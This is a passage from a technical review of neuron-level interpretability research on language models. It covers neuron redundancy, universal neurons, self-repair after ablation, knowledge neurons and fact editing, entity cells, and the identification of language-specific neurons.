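| 0.3 | 0.7 | 4,935 | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,800 | 88.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1,488 | 88.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 659 | 72.5% |

The paper's headline figure, that 85% of BERT's neurons are redundant, comes from clustering with a limit of 0.7. At that limit, neurons can share a cluster with an average correlation of only about 0.3, so one accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in another and they are not copies in any ordinary sense. A stricter limit of 0.3 removes about half the neurons. Both reductions leave the score almost unchanged, but this may be partly because classifiers do well with many different subsets of neurons, as they did with random sets in the sentiment model.

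Dalvi and colleagues report that 92% of neurons in XLNet are redundant and conclude that XLNet has more redundancy than BERT. However, their XLNet figure averages the number of neurons kept over only the four word-labelling tasks, whereas their BERT figure covers all 11 tasks. In both models, the reduction is about 85% when averaged over all 11 tasks and about 92% when averaged over the word-labelling tasks.

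The residual stream may explain the 92% figure. Each layer only adds to this running total, so dimension 17 after layer 6 is often close to dimension 17 after layer 5. Keeping one copy of every dimension and discarding the other 12 would remove 12/13 of the neurons, or 92.3%, and leave 768. For the word tasks, the clustering kept between 789 and 795 neurons in BERT. With the stricter limit of 0.3, about 95% of clusters contained only neurons from the same layer or adjacent ones. Much of the redundancy may therefore come from counting the same running total 13 times, rather than from different dimensions of one layer carrying the same information.

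Dalvi and colleagues also asked how few neurons a single task needs. They ranked all 9,984 neurons by their weights in an ElasticNet probe, then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that kept at least 97% of the original accuracy after retraining. The table gives some of their BERT results.

| Task | Neurons kept | Accuracy with all neurons | Accuracy with those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
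| Part of speech | 290 | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| Dividing text into phrases | 750 | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| Sentiment | 30 | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| Whether two questions match | 10 | 91.2% | 90.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 320 | 69.7% | 68.6% |

Even the most demanding task, dividing text into phrases, needed only 7.5% of the neurons. This is the basis for the claim that at least 92% are redundant for any given task. Dalvi and colleagues describe the reduction as lossless in places, but accuracy fell by a point or more on several tasks. For the sentence tasks, they first fine-tuned BERT on the task. This may have concentrated the relevant information in a few neurons, so the ten that suffice for matching questions might not have been enough before fine-tuning.

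"Redundant" here covers both neurons that duplicate the selected ones and neurons that have nothing to do with the task. A neuron that tracks verb tense would count as redundant for a sentiment task, even if no other neuron carried the same information.

A model may still use a neuron that can be removed. The classifier in these experiments could learn new weights for the remaining neurons, whereas BERT's later layers have fixed weights and may depend on neurons that the classifier can do without. In the small example above, the later layer uses both a and b, yet either can be removed as long as the other stays. The neuron kept from each cluster was chosen at random, so a neuron discarded in one run could have been kept in another. Zero ablation likewise failed to reveal the gender neurons that M-BERT was using.

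### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

Correlations can also show whether a neuron forms consistently when models are trained or is an accident of one training run. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT2-medium models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. They did the same with five GPT2-small models and ran a similar experiment on a small Pythia model. All the neurons they studied were MLP neurons.

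For each neuron in the first model, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations were most strongly correlated with it over 100 million tokens (words or parts of words). With thousands of candidates, some match will look good by chance. They therefore repeated the search after randomly rotating each layer of the other models, which replaces its neurons with arbitrary mixtures. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the average difference between the two best matches:

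$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{\,m}\right)$$

where $m$ runs over the other four models, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a mixture. If a neuron's best matches average 0.80 and the best mixtures average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called neurons above 0.5 universal, while acknowledging that no principle dictates this threshold.

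By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (1.27%) were universal, compared with 1.26% in the Pythia model and 4.16% in GPT2-small. Most neurons in one model therefore have no close counterpart in another that differs only in its random seed, so a list of the "top ten" neurons in one may not carry over to the other. The other model might still represent the same information, spread differently over its neurons.

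The few universal neurons were inactive on most text but occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that respond to one specific thing. They also tended to have large weights, which suggests that they matter, because training penalised large weights. Many responded to a single word, a letter of the alphabet, the previous token or a position in the text. Others responded to plurals, negation or places in Japan. In the later layers, almost all of them raised or lowered the probability of a recognisable group of words, such as years.

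*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that universal neurons appear early. More than 80% remained universal later in training, and ablating them significantly increased the models' prediction errors. This is good evidence that at least some individual neurons are real units of computation.

Universal neurons often had near-duplicates within the same model. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 that responded to the marker at the start of a text. They wondered why a model would use several neurons when one with larger output weights could do the job. The penalty on large weights may favour spreading a computation across neurons, or some duplicates may be left over from earlier in training.

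When they compared weights instead of activations, they found very few exact copies. This favours two other explanations. The neurons may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones, so they look identical on most text. Or each neuron may make a slightly different estimate of the same thing, with independent errors that partly cancel when the model adds the estimates. In either case, ablating one "duplicate" could do little harm on average and still matter on particular inputs.

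### When later parts compensate

Ablating one of two redundant neurons understates its importance because the other is already doing the same job. Ablation can also change what later parts of the model do in ways that make up for some of the damage, which researchers call self-repair. Most of the evidence for self-repair comes from attention heads and whole layers, but neurons also take part in it.

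McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla as it completed factual statements, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They first measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the score of the predicted word if nothing else changes. They then replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured all the direct effects again.

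In several examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lowered the score of the predicted word, lowered it less when the attention layer that had promoted the word was gone. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score when the ablation was in the middle layers. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore can't be the only cause of such backups, although an earlier theory attributed them to it.

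The change in the MLP layers can look like redundancy when it isn't. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), one part of a model adds 1 to a word's score, and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. If we remove the first part, the second stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though no other part does the first part's work instead.

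Rushing and Nanda tested single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct word's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the head's own direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in many of the later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

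LayerNorm causes part of the repair, without help from any other head or neuron. Before a model computes its final scores, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow slightly. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the other contributions grow by 2%. The score becomes 14.5 × 1.02, or 14.79, a loss of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that LayerNorm offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they warned against treating the figure as precise.

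How much LayerNorm contributes depends on the type of ablation. Among the tokens where one head in a small Pythia model had the largest direct effect, zero ablation reduced the norm of the residual stream on every token, mean ablation on 98.75%, and ablation with values from other text on 90.66%.

Neurons in the final MLP layer accounted for more of the repair. In over 40% of the cases studied in Llama-7B, a single one of the layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect, but the most helpful neuron varied between cases. In a similar test on a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens, so a single ranking of "repair neurons" would describe most individual tokens badly.

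Researchers disagree about whether self-repair involves backups that switch on. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that it does. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads normally help it choose "Mary". Mary's lead over John was originally 2.57, and removing these heads reduced it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, much like removing both a and b in the small example.

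Ordinary rankings miss these backups because the backups have little effect while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues ablated each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads removed, and ranked the heads by how much their effect had grown. This separated the eight backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ablation in the intact model alone. When they instead removed three different heads whose loss caused similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, no better than chance, so the method had found backups for the main heads and not just heads that react to any disturbance. To use the method, a researcher must already know which heads are the main ones.

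Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They asked four models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer. Instead of simply deleting these core neurons, the team moved them in steps between their value on a true statement and their value on a matching false one. For a given statement, they labelled the neuron's normal value +1, the midpoint 0 and the value on the opposite statement −1. They then measured how much each later neuron, or other small component, contributed to the correct answer at each step $\lambda$:

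$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

where "own" is the contribution at the midpoint and $\gamma$ is the slope. If a backup switched on only after the core neurons failed, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues found roughly straight lines instead. Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so they pushed against the core neurons even in the intact model and let up as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at two values in between fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

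Changes in normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases checked. This does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30% figure, because setting a neuron to another natural value does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream the way deleting a head does.

Zero ablation can reverse a neuron's signal instead of just removing it. Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 2, so setting the neuron to 0 for the true statement corresponds to $\lambda = -2$ on the same scale. This sends later layers a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement would. For a neuron with the values 1 and −1, zero is the midpoint, so ablation removes the signal without reversing it. Zero ablation can therefore give two neurons different scores because their normal values differ.

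Ahmad and colleagues tested only one kind of question and chose components linked to words for truth or falsity, so the proportion with negative slopes may not hold elsewhere. But they found the same pattern in GPT-2 small's name-choosing task, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. This can be consistent with the backups Gong and colleagues describe. A head with an own contribution of 0.5 and a slope of −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model ($\lambda = 1$) and 0.5 when the signal is gone ($\lambda = 0$), so if it is measured only at those two points, it looks exactly like a backup that has switched on.

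## Knowledge neurons and the facts they were said to store

Redundancy also complicates one of the best-known claims in neuron analysis, that a language model stores each fact in a few neurons. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, named these "knowledge neurons" and reported about four per fact in BERT. They built on Geva and colleagues' proposal that an MLP works like a lookup table, in which each neuron responds to a pattern in its input (the key) and adds its own column of output weights (the value) to the word's vector. All the neurons in this section are MLP neurons.

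### From a fact to four neurons

Dai and colleagues used 27,738 facts, each with several wordings. BERT had to fill in a blank, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___". They found the neurons for a fact in four steps:

1. Score every neuron at the blank by its effect on the probability of "Dublin", using integrated gradients.
2. Keep the neurons that score above 20% of the highest score for that wording.
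3. Repeat this for the other wordings, and keep only neurons that pass in more than 70% of them.
4. Raise or lower the 70% in steps of five points until the facts in a relation, such as "capital of", have between two and five neurons each on average.

With nine wordings and a 70% cut-off, a neuron has to pass in at least seven wordings. The final lists averaged 4.13 of BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons. Step four sets that average in advance, so it is not a discovery. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) left the cut-off at 70%, and the average then ranged from 0.2 neurons for one relation to 29 for another.

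Dai and colleagues hypothesised that the neurons for a fact are the same in every wording, while neurons for syntax or particular words vary. The filter in step three relies on this hypothesis but doesn't test it. If BERT used different neurons for different wordings of a fact, the filter would discard them all and keep any other neurons the wordings had in common. Every wording of the Irish fact mentions Ireland and has "Dublin" as its answer, so a neuron that promotes "Dublin" in any sentence about Ireland would pass the filter.

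Dai and colleagues did find some examples that suggest something more specific. They collected sentences from the web and hid the answer in each. The neurons for the Irish fact had an average activation of 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and −0.30 on a sentence about enjoying Dublin as Ireland's "famed city". Both sentences name Ireland and had "Dublin" hidden, but only the first is about capitals. However, these examples come from the two extremes of the activation range, so they do not show how well the neurons separate the sentences in between.

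### What suppression shows

The main evidence that the neurons matter comes from changing them. Dai and colleagues set the activations of each fact's neurons to zero or doubled them, and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer. For comparison, they used the same procedure to select neurons, but scored each neuron by its activation.

| Neurons chosen by | Set to zero | Doubled |
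|---|---|---|
| Attribution score | −29.03% | +31.17% |
| Activation | −1.47% | −1.27% |

A 29% relative drop would lower a probability of 40% to 28%, which may well leave "Dublin" as BERT's top prediction, but this is still a large effect for about four neurons.

The comparison between neurons chosen by attribution and neurons chosen by activation favours attribution for two reasons. First, the neurons chosen by activation were highly active even on random sentences, and two facts from different relations shared about half of them, so they probably had little to do with any particular fact. Second, the attribution scores come from integrated gradients, which estimate how much setting a neuron to zero would lower the answer's probability. Choosing neurons for their effect on the answer and then finding that they affect it is partly circular, though the result for doubling their activations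 is less circular.

An experiment by Dai and colleagues on whole relations provides better evidence. They took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons for place-of-birth facts and set their output weights to zero. Perplexity roughly doubled on those facts and rose by only 1.1% on other relations. Across the four relations they tested, it rose by 37% to 141% on the target relation and by 1% to 10% on the others. This shows that the effect is specific to a kind of fact, though not to a single fact.

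"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" also reports an attempt to replace individual facts. The edit subtracted the old answer's word vector from the neurons' output weights and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with 0.0% when random neurons were edited. This is weaker evidence of storage than it seems, because the edit writes the new answer into a neuron's output and so could work with any neuron that is active at the blank, whatever the neuron held before. A random neuron may be almost inactive there, so equally active neurons would have been a fairer control.

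### Different neurons for different wordings

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested the stability assumption directly on GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They located neurons separately for each of a fact's $k$ wordings and measured their consistency:

$$CS = \frac{\text{neurons selected for more than one wording}}{\text{neurons selected for any wording}}$$

If three wordings each select four neurons, and the only overlap is one neuron that two of them share, the score is 1/11, or 0.09.

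The team classed facts as inconsistent if their consistency score fell below a fixed cut-off. In GPT-2, 42% of facts were inconsistent under all three attribution methods, including that of Dai and colleagues, compared with 55% in Llama 2 and 77% in Llama 3. These percentages depend on the cut-off, but consistency was low on both sides of it. In Llama 3, with the original method, it averaged 0.03 for the inconsistent facts and 0.16 for the others.

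Noisy attribution scores could also produce low overlap, so the team checked whether erasing the neurons for one wording affected the other wordings. The table shows the results for Llama 3, where 1 is a perfect score in the first three numeric columns.

| Facts and neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated facts preserved | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, from one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
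| Inconsistent, from one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent, from all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent, consistency-aware | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons from one wording hardly affected the others. Erasing the neurons from every wording did, but it also damaged the model badly. The last row uses a new score that rewards neurons with a high average attribution across the wordings and penalises those whose attribution varies:

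$$\text{score} = \beta_1\,\mu - \beta_2\,\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ is the neuron's mean attribution, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and the team chose the weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$.

Chen and colleagues conclude that for most facts the neurons depend on the question rather than the fact, and that attention selects which ones to use. This looks too strong, because their own method found neurons that worked about as well across wordings for inconsistent facts as for consistent ones. Many "inconsistent" facts therefore do have some neurons in common across wordings, which lists made from a single wording miss or mix in with others. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) also recommends using several questions per fact, in several languages. But erasure scored only about 0.35 even on the original wording, so much of what the model needed to answer lay outside the selected neurons.

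### Grammar neurons from the same procedure

Niu and colleagues tested whether the procedure is specific to facts. They applied it to sentences such as "Carl cures ___ horses", in which BERT should prefer "those" to "that". They put each of 283 determiner-noun pairs, such as "those horses", into 1,000 different sentences and treated these as wordings of the same fact.

One neuron passed the filter for every pair with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Another passed for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and for no plural pairs. Setting the first neuron to zero also made "two", "several" and "various" less likely, which the search had not used. The grammar neurons were in the same upper layers as the fact neurons and about as consistent across sentences.

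Suppressing the neurons changed BERT's probabilities much more than its answers. The probability of "those" fell to 39% of its original value, and the probability of "that" roughly tripled. Yet BERT still preferred the right determiner in 94.8% of cases, down from 100%, and in three similar tests accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 points. If BERT originally gave "those" a probability of 10% and "that" 0.1%, for example, the same changes would make them 3.9% and 0.3%, and "those" would still be much more likely.

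Editing facts through knowledge neurons was also unreliable. Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues (2023) on two models and two sets of facts. The method changed the answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the set of facts. Suppressing grammar neurons in Llama 2 had weaker effects than in the smaller models, perhaps because each neuron matters less in a larger model.

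Niu and colleagues propose instead that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns", regularities in which words go together, and that these do not amount to knowledge. As evidence, they point out that suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. That word usually comes with a plural noun but does not require one, as "scattered rioting" shows. This is weak evidence against a neuron for grammatical number, because information that a noun is plural should make "scattered" more likely, and losing that information would have the same effect.

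The low rate of changed answers is also compatible with the original claim if other neurons hold the same information. But the grammar experiments do establish that passing the filter is not enough to show that a neuron stores a fact. The procedure finds neurons that reliably influence a particular answer, but researchers need other evidence to work out what kind of information those neurons carry.

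A small experiment on GPT-2 small suggests that some knowledge neurons may carry no information specific to the fact they were said to store. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, scored neurons in the last layer on 20 factual prompts and took the top 20 for each. Eight neurons were each in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts. Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. Balogh argues that these neurons adjust predictions that attention has already formed, often by pushing towards common words such as "the".

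This result is hard to compare with BERT, where facts from different relations shared almost no knowledge neurons. Balogh took 20 neurons per prompt from a single layer, whereas Dai and colleagues kept about four per fact from all layers. The increase in probability is also surprising, because removing a neuron with a high positive attribution score should lower the probability. Either the ranking included neurons with large negative scores, or removing 20 neurons together has a very different effect from removing each one alone.

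### Whether an edited fact carries over

An edit that changes what a model knows should also change its answers to closely related questions. Niu and colleagues tested this with ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues (2022) that rewrites part of a middle layer's MLP weights. ROME does not pick out individual neurons, so the test concerns the broader idea that MLPs store facts, not the neurons Dai and colleagues found.

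One test used synonyms. After changing the philosopher Anaxagoras's field of work from philosophy to linguistics, the team checked whether the model now preferred "linguist" to "philosopher" as his occupation. The other two tests reversed a relation. For example, if an edit makes Ottawa the capital of Italy, the model should prefer "Ottawa" to "Rome" when asked for Italy's capital. The table shows how often the edit worked, followed by how often the model's answers to the related questions changed to match.

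| Test | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Field of work to occupation | 99.8% → 52.4% | 100% → 58.4% |
| City's country to country's capital | 96.4% → 23.7% | 100% → 33.4% |
| Country's capital to city's country | 99.8% → 25.2% | 100% → 33.6% |

The last row is a somewhat unfair test. If the capital of Canada becomes Rome, the model has to give Rome as the capital of Canada rather than of Italy, even though the edit allows Rome to be the capital of both. The results are just as low in the row above, which avoids this problem because a country normally has one capital. The synonym results are also better than they look, because the unedited model would presumably favour the original occupation rather than choose evenly between the two options. ROME therefore changed more than one exact phrase, but much less than a change in knowledge should.

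Locating a fact also does not predict where editing it will work best. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layers identified as important by causal tracing, the location method behind ROME, did not match the layers where edits succeeded.

### Pairs that cover for each other

Suppressing knowledge neurons may sometimes have only a weak effect because other neurons can take their place. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for such interchangeable neurons in multilingual BERT and mGPT, a multilingual model that predicts text from left to right, and later in BERT and GPT-2. They called them degenerate knowledge neurons, after the biological term for different structures that can do the same job.

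In their definition, a degenerate set is one in which suppressing only some of the neurons barely lowers the probability of the right answer, but suppressing all of them lowers it a lot. Testing every combination would take too long, so the team considered only pairs and searched in two steps:

1. Suppress each of the fact's knowledge neurons alone, and keep those that lower the probability by no more than a small threshold.
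2. Suppress every pair of the remaining neurons, and keep the pairs that lower it by more than a large threshold.

For ten neurons, this takes at most 10 single-neuron tests and 45 pair tests. A researcher who ranked neurons by suppressing them one at a time would discard the neurons found in step two.

The paraphrase filter can also discard neurons that BERT relies on for a fact. Suppose BERT relies on one neuron in five of nine wordings of the fact and on a second neuron in the other four. Neither reaches the 70% cut-off, so the filter discards both, even though the fact depends on one or the other in every wording.

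The pattern of small effects alone and a large effect together is how Chen and colleagues selected the pairs, so it can't also count as a finding about them. They do not report average effects or the number of pairs expected by chance. Depending on the thresholds, a pair could also qualify without any redundancy. If the small threshold were 5 percentage points and the large one 8, two independent neurons that each lowered the probability by 4.5 points would pass, because together they would lower it by 9. A stricter test would ask whether the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones:

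$$\Delta_{ab} - (\Delta_a + \Delta_b) > 0$$

where each $\Delta$ is the drop in probability from suppressing those neurons.

The search can also miss redundancy. It overlooks groups of three or more neurons in which any one is enough. It also starts only from neurons with high attribution scores, and two neurons that mask each other's importance may score too low to be included.

Chen and colleagues distinguish these neurons from simple duplicates, which a model could lose without harm. Besides the fact they share, each neuron in a pair may help with another fact of its own, so deleting either could harm the model. They did not test this directly, but they used the neurons' activation to tell true statements from false ones, which worked better than asking the models. In English, this raised multilingual BERT's F1 score from 0.362 to 0.541. But they did not try the same method with ordinary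 knowledge neurons, so the improvement may have nothing to do with degeneracy.

### Neurons for people and places

The best recent evidence for localised knowledge concerns the subjects of facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", single neurons that respond to a particular person, place or organisation. They studied 200 well-known entities in seven models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral.

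Dai and colleagues had varied the wording of one fact. Yona and colleagues varied the fact, with prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and measured neurons at the last token of the name. They first expressed each neuron's activation as $z$, its distance from its usual average in standard deviations, and then scored the neuron by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

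across the prompts. A neuron scores highly if its activation is both unusual and steady whenever the name appears. The top neuron became the candidate for that entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the clearest results, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers.

The team tested the candidate neurons by multiplying their activations by a negative number. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 reduced a measure of the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed a test for this kind of selective loss. Multiplying by −3 reverses a neuron's signal instead of only removing it, so it is a harsher intervention than zero ablation and gives weaker evidence that the model needs the neuron.

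The reverse experiment is more impressive. The team replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average vector of many entities, and then switched on one entity's neuron. They used 109 questions that the model had answered correctly with the real name, counting an answer as correct if the first token of a right answer was among the model's five most likely predictions. With the right neuron switched on, the model answered 63.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 1.8% with another entity's neuron and 1.8% with the average vector alone. Using several neurons per entity worked for 42 of 79 entities, barely more than the 41 for which a single neuron worked.

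The 63.3% is somewhat optimistic, because the team tuned the strength of the intervention for each entity and used only neurons that had passed the suppression test. The effects were also weaker in the other six models, and the entities were all popular. But tuning probably doesn't explain such a large gap between the right neuron and the wrong one. In several examples, the same neuron also ranked first for misspellings, acronyms and names in other languages, so it does not seem to depend on one string of letters.

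An entity cell identifies who a question is about, and later layers supply the answer. The same neuron helps the model answer questions about Obama's spouse and his birthplace, so it can't contain either answer by itself. It therefore doesn't store a fact in the sense that Dai and colleagues proposed.

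## Neurons selected for a single language

Some researchers have looked for neurons that respond to one language, whatever the text is about. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, argued that a multilingual model's ability in each language depends mainly on a small set of such neurons. Calling a neuron "French" can mean that it fires mainly on French text, that the model's French depends on it, or that changing it would improve the model's French, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

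### Selection by entropy

Tang and colleagues call their method language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. It scores MLP neurons by how often they fire:

1. Run 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language through the model. For each neuron, record $p_k$, the share of tokens in language $k$ on which its activation is above zero.
2. Divide each $p_k$ by their sum, so that the results $p'_k$ add up to 1.
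3. Compute the entropy, which is low if the neuron does most of its firing in one or two languages and highest if it fires equally often in all of them:

$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k$$

4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that seldom fire in any language. Assign each one to every language in which $p_k$ exceeds a threshold, which was 0.515 for Llama 2 70B.

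In gated models such as Llama, the activation in step one is the gate's output, $\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)$, before the multiplication that produces the MLP neuron's final value.

The table shows four invented neurons and three languages, with an entropy limit of 0.8 and a firing threshold of 0.5.

| Neuron | French | Chinese | Japanese | Entropy | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.51 | French |
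| B | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.77 | Chinese and Japanese |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 | None (fires everywhere) |
| D | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.51 | None (seldom fires) |

For neuron A, the normalised values are 0.86, 0.07 and 0.07. French contributes 0.13 to the entropy, and the other two languages contribute 0.19 each. Neuron B counts as specific to two languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that LAPE allows this for any shared neuron with a low enough score.

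### Selection by average precision

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, instead measured how well a neuron's activation identifies a language. They took 500 texts in each of six languages, averaged the neuron's activation over each text, and ranked the texts by this average, highest first. At each French text in the ranking, one can calculate what share of the texts so far are French. The neuron's average precision for French is the average of these shares. If there were only two French texts, ranked first and third, the average precision would be (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83.

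Kojima and colleagues selected the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest, because a neuron whose activation is reliably low on French text also identifies French. They counted 1,359,872 neurons in Llama 2 7B, while Tang and colleagues counted about 352,000. The larger total is consistent with counting the outputs of every attention and MLP matrix.

LAPE and average precision can disagree. LAPE rejects a neuron that fires all the time, averaging 3 on French text and 1 on everything else, even though its average precision for French is close to 1. Neuron B passes LAPE, but its average precision for Chinese would be only about 0.5 if Japanese texts were mixed evenly among the Chinese ones.

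Average precision therefore tends to leave out shared neurons, which helps explain why Kojima and colleagues found an overlap of less than 5% between any two languages. In an XGLM model with 564 million parameters, Chinese and Japanese had 27 of their 2,000 neurons in common, when about 18 would be expected by chance. Using LAPE, Tang and colleagues found that Chinese and Japanese shared about 25% of their neurons in Llama 2 70B. The two studies also used different models, but the difference in scoring method alone could make the overlap smaller in the first study.

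### What the neurons respond to

A neuron's LAPE score depends on which languages the researcher includes. Without French in the example, neuron B's entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two languages, and the neuron no longer looks specific to any language. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a limitation of LAPE.

Removing the neurons that LAPE selected for English in Llama 3.1 8B had different effects in two studies that compared English with different sets of languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared English with six other human languages and found that removing the selected neurons did no measurable damage. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared English with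 11 programming languages and found that removing the selected neurons harmed English but hardly affected code.

LAPE can also miss neurons because it ignores negative values. SiLU can output values down to about −0.28, so a neuron might output −0.25 on English text and −0.02 on all other text without ever counting as active. The distribution-aware method compares the full range of a neuron's values in each language, and it did find English neurons whose removal increased the model's log loss on English Wikipedia by 1.47, which multiplies perplexity by about 4.3.

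LAPE selects many of the same neurons for related languages. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied it to 21 languages in Llama 3.1 8B and found that Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's set, which could more accurately be called Scandinavian neurons. Programming languages can be even harder to separate. Kargaran and colleagues found no clearly effective set for C# or Java in Llama 3.1, and in CodeLlama 7B only the English set worked well. They also warn that LAPE is "highly dependent" on its thresholds, and that its default settings give languages sets of different sizes, so they selected the same number of neurons, about 400, for each language.

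A neuron that fires for a language may be responding only to its writing system. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* by identifying neurons separately from two versions of the same sentences, one in the usual script and one in Latin letters. In Llama 3.2 1B, the Jaccard overlap between the two sets of neurons was typically below 0.3 for languages such as Hindi and Chinese. When they shuffled the words within each sentence, the overlap with the original set was often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. This suggests that the selected neurons depend much more on letters and words than on grammar. Larger models showed the same split between scripts even though they could translate romanised text reasonably well, so a failure to understand that text does not fully explain the result.

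*A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applied LAPE to ParsBERT, a model for Persian, and found many neurons specific to Japanese but few or none for English, French, German or Turkish. These Japanese-specific neurons may respond to unfamiliar characters and have little to do with an ability to process Japanese.

Shuffled and romanised sentences don't test whether a different corpus would yield the same neurons. A direct test would be to identify French neurons once from Wikipedia and once from novels, then compare the lists. The existing evidence is indirect. Gurgurov and colleagues used a large web collection and Mondal and colleagues used Wikipedia, with different sets of languages. Both found the most language neurons around layers 27 and 28 of Llama 3.1, though the individual neurons could still differ. Intervening on the distribution-aware English neurons, which were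 selected on Wikipedia, also did as much damage on a separate set of sentences, so at least their effect carries over to other text.

### What the model loses without them

Tang and colleagues set each language's neurons to zero and measured perplexity in every language. Perplexity rose mainly in the language whose neurons they had removed, but removing Chinese neurons also raised it in Japanese, and vice versa, and removing French neurons raised it in Spanish. They then had GPT-4 grade Llama 2 70B's answers to general questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The table shows how the average grade changed, with the language of the questions across the top.

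| Neurons removed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
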